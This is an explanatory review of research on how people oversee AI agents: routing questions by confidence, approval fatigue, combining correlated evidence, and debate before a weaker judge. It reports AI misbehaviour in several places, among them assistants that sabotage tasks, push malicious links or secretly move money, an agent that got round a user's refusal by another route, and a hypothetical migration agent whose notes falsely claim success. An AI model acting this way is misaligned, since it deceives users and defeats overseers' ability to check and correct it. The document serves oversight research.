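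In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the result beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science questions, factual questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and 420 people gave their own answers. The researchers dropped one source because the model got nearly all of its items right, used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952.

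The model alone was right on 68.9% of these items, and people's majority votes were right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four more correct answers out of 952. The researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect an effect that small only 5.4% of the time, compared with the 5% of the time it would report an effect when none existed. The result is therefore consistent with no gain or with a somewhat larger one.

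People were right and the model wrong on only 85 items, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy above 77.8%. The routing rule sent people just 9 of these items. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 0.70, not far below the 0.77 to 0.81 it had on items it got right. Because the two groups overlap so much, any confidence threshold high enough to catch the 76 would also send people many questions that the model would have answered better.

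Confidence was the worst guide to correctness on the deception transcripts, where the question was whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. On a mixed sample of questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the deception transcripts, the figure was about 50%, which is no better than chance. Researchers can often correct a consistently overconfident model by rescaling its confidence, but rescaling can't help when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

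Some of this failure may come from the labels. In one of the three deception sets, Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent had completed its secret task. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed would count as honest, so a model or person who noticed the attempt and called it deceptive would be marked wrong. The poor result for confidence came mainly from that set.

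The two studies conflict less than their overall results suggest. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on factual questions that people could look up, the task closest to Google DeepMind's. That is a difference of only three questions out of 180, but it is about the same size as the 1.6-point gain in the earlier study. Routing may help only on questions where the model's uncertainty is informative and a person with a search engine can resolve it.

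Xu and colleagues also looked at which mistakes people and the model made. In conversations with a manipulative assistant, people noticed social tricks, such as steering the user towards handing over a researcher's email address, while the model noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links. Routing cases by the kind of question might therefore work better than routing them by confidence. The researchers found these patterns after the fact in a small number of cases, so the idea still needs its own test.

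The study showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on items where the model was least confident. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The study did not repeat the condition that had worked best, which was showing quotations without a verdict.

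People adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong, which the researchers describe as over-reliance. They did no worse on those items than people without help, so the result doesn't show over-reliance in the stricter sense used here. The suggestions failed to help people catch the model's errors, which is a milder problem than the harm that reasoning and verdicts caused in the Google DeepMind study.

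### Giving people only the uncertain parts

Another approach routes parts of a question to people instead of whole questions. In the subtask delegation condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine sub-questions and proposed an answer to each with a confidence score. People had to answer the sub-questions where confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could comment on the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

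This worked on some questions that split naturally into separate lookups. On the low-confidence factual questions, accuracy rose from 45% for unaided people to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone did equally well, and people had answered almost none of the sub-questions. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3% (1 of 12). On some of these, the model was confident in every sub-answer and sent nothing to a person, but the final answer was wrong.

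On the 17 deception transcripts in this test, delegation got every answer wrong. Majority votes of unaided people were right on 9 of them, and the model alone was right on 14. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this case into ten sub-questions about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 sub-questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and confidently answered all of them itself. None of the sub-questions in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

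Getting a yes-or-no question wrong seventeen times out of seventeen is worse than guessing. The combining step may have treated a lack of suspicious findings as proof of innocence, or may not have addressed the question at all. Either way, the people involved had little chance to help, because the model had already chosen what to ask them.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write sub-questions about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour matches its stated goal. In the migration, a model that splits the log by topic would write sub-questions about row counts, backups and permissions, and might write none about whether the agent's notes on its own work are true. The reviewer should therefore write the main questions herself, or at least check the model's list against the decision she has to make. Xu and colleagues also suggest showing people the entire conversation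 with the suspicious passages highlighted.

### Confirmation bias and judging first

Hiding the model's verdict doesn't help if the reviewer already knows it. At a gate she usually does, because an agent that submits its work is in effect claiming to have finished it. In the migration, she has read the closing message that lists all ten requirements as met. Recchia and colleagues studied how such knowledge affects people's own research, and they describe the problem as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

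In the experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

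Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment, where they earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had copied the model's answers. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%.

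Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the verb. Checking that the model translated the opening words correctly doesn't help someone decide which answer is right, but it may make them trust the model more.

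Half of the participants also received a list of research questions the model had written to help people check its answer. One question on the list for the funeral sentence was whether those shared opening words were correct. The lists did not improve accuracy, and in the first wave the group with lists was slightly less accurate (72% against 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. So a model's advice on where to look can waste a reviewer's time even if it contains no verdict.

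Making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice may reduce over-reliance, and Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zana Buçinca and others as evidence that it can. But the freelancers had given their own estimate first and still drifted towards wrong answers. Judging first may still have helped them, but every participant did it, so there was no comparison group. The freelancers also knew little about the subjects, so their first estimates were close to guesses and gave them little reason to resist the model. A database engineer with a view of her own might be more likely to keep it.

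She could also commit to a test instead of a verdict. Before opening the agent's message or the evidence record, she could list what she would expect to see if customers had gone missing and what would rule that out. The list would include a customer count from before the transfer job, so she would be unlikely to miss that the record lacks one.

Another defence is to show the case for both answers, though the evidence for it is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read the model's arguments for each answer before questioning it. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model's own answer was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer overall. But their total accuracy was not significantly higher, and the benefit appeared in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Google DeepMind's raters gained nothing from opposing analyses.

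### Approving too many requests

People in these experiments spent at least a few minutes on each case, but many decisions at a gate take seconds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was built to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both describe people approving requests out of habit, a problem often called approval fatigue.

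Planted errors test a reviewer's care better than approval rates do, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

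These figures come from a company explaining why it had replaced most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Even so, real reviewers could do several times better than 13.6% and still be unreliable. In the counting rule, c would be about 0.14 for this kind of check.

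Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Someone who reviews finished work carefully may therefore still approve the actions that produced it without close review.

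Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not random, so the survey can't show causation. But it doesn't support the idea that warnings alone will make reviewers more careful.

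Approval requests can fail as a safeguard because there are too many of them or because they leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

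A long record of approvals is a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit.

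Two findings fit the view that people pay more attention when they have something concrete to assess. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because they may reject a plan for reasons of taste. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

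The automatic check in Claude Code is similar in principle to the quotation condition in the fact-checking study. It reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't read the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could hide instructions. When Anthropic added both kinds of text, the check did worse on a test set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. That set contained only 52 actions, and the full check still missed 17% of them. A human reviewer, however, often needs the tools' output as evidence.

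It would be more useful to show her a few decisions, described by their effects, than a stream of commands. A request to run the migration's transfer script gives her almost nothing to judge. If the request had been to copy 1.2 million customers and skip any whose name the script couldn't convert, she would have had a reason to ask how many it would skip.

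## Combining the pieces into a conclusion

The reviewer can read every item in an accurate evidence record correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the record lists three items supporting the claim that the migration lost no customers: the matching row counts, a dashboard showing 1,204,816 customers, and the agent's note giving the same number. If the figures in the dashboard and the note both came from entry 2,317, which was recorded after the job had dropped 212 customers, she has one piece of evidence, not three.

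All three items are true, and the mistake comes from combining them. This differs from compounding errors, where at least one part is wrong.

### Separating reading from combining

Many systems put all the sources into one prompt and ask a model for a conclusion. Wu (2026) argues in *Split the Labor* that this mixes two different jobs. Reading a source takes context and flexible judgement, while combining the readings takes fixed arithmetic that treats every case alike. The arithmetic can also end without a conclusion, whereas a model asked for one tends to supply it. In Wu's design, a model reads each source separately and returns an evidence tuple, a short record with four fields. A fixed rule then combines the tuples.

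| Field | What it holds | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The answer the source points to | Customers lost |
| Reliability bucket | A grade for this kind of reading | High |
| Rationale | The reason for the reading | The job could not convert some names |
| Provenance | Where the evidence is | Entry 1,088 |

The reading model does more here than in an evidence record, because it also interprets each source and leaves only the combining to something else. The reliability bucket is meant to limit the damage from bad readings. It depends on things that code can observe, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it, rather than on the model's stated confidence, which is often a poor guide. Anyone with a set of past cases can then measure how often readings in each bucket were right.

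Wu tested the reading half on a company's recorded sales conversations, where the model had to work out why a deal ended as it did. When the model read the conversations one at a time, with a summary of the earlier ones, 82% of the reasons it gave were correct, but it found only 46% of the true reasons. When it read everything at once, 65% of the reasons it gave were correct and it found 61% of the true ones. The test had 33 cases, too few to establish which method is better.

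### Counting votes and weighing evidence

The simplest way to combine readings is to count votes and accept a label once enough sources support it. Suppose a label has a 20% chance of being true before a model reads any sources. For each source it reads, the model reports a true label 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. It then reads two sources and reports the label for both.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each reading multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that reading is if the label is true than if it is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, for a reading with the label and 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, for a reading without it.

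| | Three sources read | Six sources read |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two readings with the label | × 4.5 × 4.5 | × 4.5 × 4.5 |
| Readings without the label | One: ÷ 8 | Four: ÷ 4,096 |
| Final odds | 0.63 | 0.0012 |
| Probability that the label is true | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Votes for the label | 2 | 2 |

A vote count treats the two cases alike, although one probability is about 300 times the other. For the label to be more likely true than false, it would need support from three out of three sources, four out of six, or seven out of ten. A fixed threshold of two votes therefore becomes easier to pass as the model reads more sources. Wu calls this count-scale drift. The drift is worse with more reliable readers, since their failure to find something is stronger evidence that it isn't there. A reviewer who counts votes could become more likely to accept a false claim because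 her structuring model searched more thoroughly.

The argument applies only if a reading without the label is evidence against that label. A list of backup times would not show lost customers even if there were some, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds. To combine the readings properly, the reviewer needs to know whether the model searched a relevant source and found nothing or had no relevant source to search.

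Weighting the votes by hand doesn't solve the problem. Wu's own system gives each reading a weight of 0, 0.3 or 1 and accepts a label when the weights add up to 1. Four readings weighted 0.3 therefore count for more than one weighted 1. Suppose the weaker kind of reading reports a label 55% of the time when it is true and 35% of the time when it is false, and the rates for the stronger kind are 95% and 5%. The four weak readings together multiply the odds that the label is true by about 6, while the single strong one multiplies them by 19.

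A better rule multiplies likelihood ratios estimated from past cases and compares the resulting probability with a fixed threshold. Wu derives this rule, but the running system still uses the hand-set weights. None of the experiments compares the two rules, so the case for the better one is mathematical. Estimating the ratios also requires enough past cases with known answers, which a company that migrates its database once a decade won't have.

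### Ten reports that share an assumption

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right answer only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs many indicators of whether AI systems are conscious, cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that had each done their own reporting.

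In an invented example, ten reports examine whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Each has a 90% chance of being positive if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't, so a positive report favours "safe" by 3 to 1. All ten are positive. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose all ten reports assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case each report comes out positive 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. If the system is safe, the chance of ten positive reports is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, as before. If it is unsafe, the chance is

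0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.000005 + 0.035.

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. The combined ratio is 0.35/0.035, or about 10 to 1.

| Positive reports | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |

If "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely at the start, the remaining chance that the system is unsafe is 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 59,000. More reports of the same kind can't help, because the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. Testing the assumption can lower that chance, and if it falls from 10% to 1%, the same ten reports are worth about 100 to 1.

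*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) raises this problem for plans to have AI agents do safety research. The agents' research would feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. In the paper's example, agents write ten papers that each support this conclusion, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but an assessment that treats them as independent will still be far too confident.

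Dependence between papers is probably a bigger problem for research by AI agents than for human research, because agents share weights and training data and can produce so many papers that the connections become hard to trace. Human reviewers also share biases. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the connections, since a group can be dependent even if no two of its members are. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

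Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight protocols, including debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, do not handle correlated evidence well. These protocols split a question into parts and rely on the answers being easy to recombine. In debate, for instance, the claim rests on a deductive argument, so it holds if all the steps hold. In a safety assessment, however, the answer to each part is a probability, and somebody has to work out how those probabilities depend on each other.

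The criticism applies to Ought's film-review experiment, where a claim passed if every step passed and nobody asked whether the steps shared a weakness. But it is an argument rather than an experimental result. A protocol could also add a sub-question about what the reports have in common, though answering it may take as much judgement as answering the original question.

One remedy they mention is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which others. The calculation for the ten reports is a small example, with one shared assumption connected to every report. Such a network can include only assumptions that somebody has identified. They also propose "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies and is scored on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Fewer studies mean fewer connections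 to model. A simpler option is to have an agent pick the most important papers, but it may leave out ones that matter, just as a structuring model may omit evidence that a reviewer needs.

A cruder method is to count correlated reports as a smaller number of independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to groups of AI auditors, and Wu proposes the same discount for sources with a common origin. If n reports have a correlation of ρ with each other, they count as

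n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of reports can count as more than two.

Wu calls the discount a heuristic, and it can fail, as it does for the ten reports. If the system is unsafe, the correlation between any two reports is only about 0.14, so the formula counts the ten as 4.4 independent reports. At 2.5 to 1 each, these combine to about 57 to 1, but the correct figure is 10 to 1. The formula uses an average correlation, which gives too little weight to a rare event that makes all the reports wrong together.

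It is hard to find out which reports share an origin. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a method that removes duplicate reports by comparing their content. The method responded strongly to how the reports presented their evidence and barely at all to whether they came from the same evidence. The migration reviewer therefore needs provenance that goes further back than the log entry and shows which program produced the number in the dashboard and where that program got it.

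### When code combines the evidence

Fixed rules look best in *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026), which uses 100 tasks from a benchmark of office work. In each task, a model reads the transcript of a sales call and must say whether the customer's budget, authority, need or timeline rules out the deal. In 31 cases, the sales representative said the budget or timeline was fine, but the company's price list or installation policy showed it wasn't. A model that read only the transcript accepted the representative's claim in 29 of them.

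Balakavi then changed the model's task so that "the model reads, code decides". The model extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and code checked them against the price list and the policy. This caught 28 of the 31. If a customer wants nine units at $599.99 and has $4,000, the code finds that the order is over budget, whatever the representative said.

This comparison favours the code, because the model had no price list. But when GPT-4o-mini also received the company's records, its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. It found more of the real problems but also reported many that didn't exist. The fairest comparison uses the same extracted facts and changes only whether the model or the code checks the budget and timeline.

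| Model | Correct when the model checks, % | Correct when code checks, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 80 |

With the better models, code's advantage shrinks to a few points, which could be due to chance. Balakavi also discloses working for a company that sells software built this way.

Code needs an exact rule and enough facts to apply it. Before running a second test, on whether price quotes followed company regulations, Balakavi predicted at least 85% accuracy, but none of the rules Balakavi tried exceeded about 68%, because quotes with identical facts had different official answers. The rule must also be correct. During development, reading the installation policy's thresholds in the wrong direction lowered accuracy on the first task by about 50 percentage points.

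The code's result also depends on what the model extracts. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) describes a system that selects events from an agent's history and uses code to add them up. The benefit varied with the task, and the main remaining difficulty was specifying which events to count. In the migration, code with correct arithmetic could still report zero lost customers if nobody had specified that "cannot convert string" means a lost customer.

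### When a stronger model combines it

A strong model might recognise connections that no rule anticipated. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) starts with known connections to test whether models weigh them correctly. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source, and an exact formula gives the correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they always err together.

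When told the exact degree of dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers. Smaller models from the same companies did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. When a verbal description of the dependence replaced the exact figures, the two strong models came that close only 32% and 44% of the time, respectively. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the formula for the correct probability still used the exact figures, which the models no longer had.

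Shao and colleagues also tried the common instruction to count each source only once. The two strong models followed it perfectly and became less accurate whenever the extra reports contained new information, because they were ignoring four of the six reports. The instruction helped Haiku when a source's reports were strongly dependent. Counting each source once is right when its reports are copies, but it wastes evidence when they are partly independent observations.

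Outside the laboratory, evidence is seldom labelled to show which pieces depend on each other. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, used clinical trials that had each produced several papers. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two new papers came from an independent trial, and it answered correctly in all 30 calls across three treatments. In 15 separate calls, they asked it to combine the evidence for each treatment, and every time it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support.

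For two further treatments, telling the model to combine the evidence by trial reduced this error from 8 calls in 10 to none, and the model still gave credit to papers from independent trials. Two smaller models kept making the error. The sample of treatments is tiny, and newer models may do better.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between the judgments models can make and the ones they use. On logic problems, models adopted a proposed answer 93% to 100% of the time even though they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it. So when a model judges whether two items share an origin, it is safer to record its answer and have code group the items before any model or person weighs them than to trust the model to remember its answer when it combines them.

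### When a person combines it

People are most useful for problems that nobody wrote down in advance. A database engineer who sees the figure 1,204,816 in three places may wonder whether all three came from one counter, and she can check. She also knows things the log doesn't contain, such as which of the company's systems tend to copy each other's numbers.

But people aren't naturally good at discounting repeated evidence. Shao and colleagues cite experiments on correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related information as if it were independent. Few reviewers who see ten positive reports would guess that the last five add almost nothing.

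Strong models combined evidence almost perfectly when they knew exactly how the items were related, but less well when they had to work out the relationships or had only a rough description of them. This suggests that the engineer's time is best spent identifying which items share an origin and which assumptions they all depend on, perhaps starting from a list that a strong model proposes. Code can then do the arithmetic. None of these studies tested this arrangement or compared code, a strong model and a person on the same evidence.

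### Leaving the question open

Whoever combines the evidence should be able to abstain, which means reporting that the evidence doesn't settle the question. At a gate, an abstention leads to escalation. How often this should happen depends on the losses from escalation and from each kind of error. Suppose that escalating a case always settles it but carries a loss of 1, while approving an unsafe system carries a loss of 50 and rejecting a safe one a loss of 5. Approval then makes sense only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 1 in 50, or 2%. Rejection makes sense only if the chance that it is safe is below 1 in 5, or 20%. All other cases should be escalated.

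With the ten positive reports and even starting odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.002% if the reports are independent, so the reviewer should approve it. If they rely on the shared assumption, the chance is 9%, and she should escalate.

Some systems already include this outcome. In *CLEAR* (2026), a system for medical questions, the combining model can reply that it needs more search if the evidence is insufficient, contradictory or doesn't distinguish between the competing answers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a written rule instead. It rates a property of AI systems as "highly plausible" if at least one sound study supports it and no credible study contradicts it, and as "speculative" if the studies contradict each other and nothing resolves the conflict. This rule prevents double counting, because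 ten sound studies with a shared assumption earn the same rating as one, but it also gives no credit when independent studies corroborate each other.

A system that can't abstain has to turn missing information into a yes or a no. In Balakavi's system, if a product isn't in the price list, the code doesn't flag the budget, so a deal with an unknown price passes that check. A gate should instead escalate any requirement that can't be decided from the record.

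Neither Wu nor Balakavi measured how much abstention helps. Wu's system gives no reason for a deal's outcome if the weights don't add up to 1, but the test left out every case in which "not determinable" was the correct answer. Balakavi lists a reliable signal for escalation among the things the system still lacks. Abstaining too often adds to approval fatigue. The probability reflects only the doubts somebody included in the calculation. If nobody notices the shared assumption, the ten reports lead to a confident approval, and the case never reaches her.

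## Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each has a reason to attack the other's answer, and so to look for the assumption or log entry that everyone else has overlooked. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method mainly for training models, with a human picking the winner. Most experiments since then have tested only whether the judge reaches the right answer, which is also what matters at a gate.

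### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model gave more true and useful information. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They expect this to hold for some questions and judges but not others, and leave the question of which ones to experiment.

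In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each model disputes the other's last statement instead of listing beaches or temperatures. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. A model also loses if it drops its line of argument and recommends Hawaii instead.

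The full case for either destination is a tree of every point and counterpoint, and a debate follows one branch. If both sides choose their best reply at every step, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge the moves can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

Suppose two models have read the whole migration log and debate whether any customer record went missing. The defender says none did, quoting the matching counts at entries 2,317 and 3,940. The challenger replies that customers disappeared before the first count, and quotes entry 1,088, where the transfer job could not convert 212 names. A program has matched this quotation to the log, so the defender can't deny it. The defender says instead that the job saved those customers on a second attempt, at entry 1,140. The challenger answers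 that the second attempt was for invoices. The reviewer opens the entry and confirms this. She has needed only four of the log's 4,000 entries, including one that the evidence record left out.

Entry 1,140 doesn't prove that the customers are gone, because another entry in the log could show that the job saved them. The judge infers that there is no such entry because the defender hasn't cited one, which is reasonable only if the defender is competent. She also depends on the challenger's competence. If the challenger overlooks entry 1,088, the defender wins with two accurate quotations.

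The narrowing also suits some disputes better than others. A debater can win by refuting one of its opponent's points, which works when the conclusion depends on all of them. But each of the 300 retries is only weak evidence of a failing disk, so refuting one changes little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if that confidence is overstated. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

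### What perfect debaters could achieve

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps H takes grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, so the computation stays manageable as questions get longer. H reads the question and the debate, and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false".

Working alone, H can settle only questions that are manageable to begin with. If one adviser may hand it a solution to check, like a completed sudoku, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two opponents who take turns, the defender of a claim can win if

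there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a statement x₂ such that, for every reply y₂, … H(question, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

Irving and colleagues prove that, for any question in a class called PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from a debate of manageable length, provided both sides play optimally. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go if the number of moves is limited. No one could examine every possible game, but two perfect players can answer the question by playing one, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

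Repeated halving lets a short debate cover a huge calculation. Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers, and it works equally well for a sum. Suppose the defender claims that the 1.2 million customers in the new database owe a certain total, and the challenger disagrees. The defender must then give totals for the first and second halves of the customer list, and these must add up to the overall figure. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the challenger says which. After at most 21 halvings they are arguing about what one customer owes, and the judge looks it up. A missing customer is even simpler to deal with, because the challenger can name one. A single lookup then replaces the 17,000 or so random lookups that the counting rule would need.

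The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Both debaters find the best possible move every time. In the original version, this could require the honest side to do an exponential amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes this demand with protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.
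- The judge never makes a mistake. For each problem, the theorem supplies a judge program that suits it, whereas a company has to use the reviewers it employs. Irving and colleagues worry that people rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.
- Debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.
- The honest side can find the flaw in a false argument, which fails for obfuscated arguments.

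Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it identified the digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. It won on 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. A reviewer can require a similar commitment by making each side state its full claim before it sees the other's evidence.

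### Experiments with a hidden story

The earliest experiments with written arguments and human judges did not support debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers a question about a long story, two possible answers, and 90 seconds to search the text. On the largest group of questions, workers with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy was 73.3% when they also saw short quotations that a writer had picked for each answer, and 71.7% when they saw both the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

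Those arguments did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges, picked for their skill, had five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When the scoring gave them a strong reason to abstain unless they were sure, the arguments had no effect on how often they answered wrongly.

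In both studies the judges could look things up in the story but couldn't question the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed both conditions. Their judges never saw the story, could ask questions, and chose when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters were people from a university debating team, standing in for future models. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which a lone debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of what happens when a model trained on human ratings learns to sound right.

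Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden story, with models as debaters and both models and people as judges. The table shows the judges' accuracy in the two studies.

| Debaters and judges | No help, % | Consultancy, % | Debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80 | 78 |
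| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The 88% is close to the score of about 89% for people who read the stories at leisure. The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is less certain. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues began collecting consultancies months after the debates, with a partly different group of participants.

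Debate has no advantage in the second row because GPT-4 was a poor liar. When it defended a wrong answer, judges caught it 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants. GPT-4 also debated poorly, often repeating itself. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

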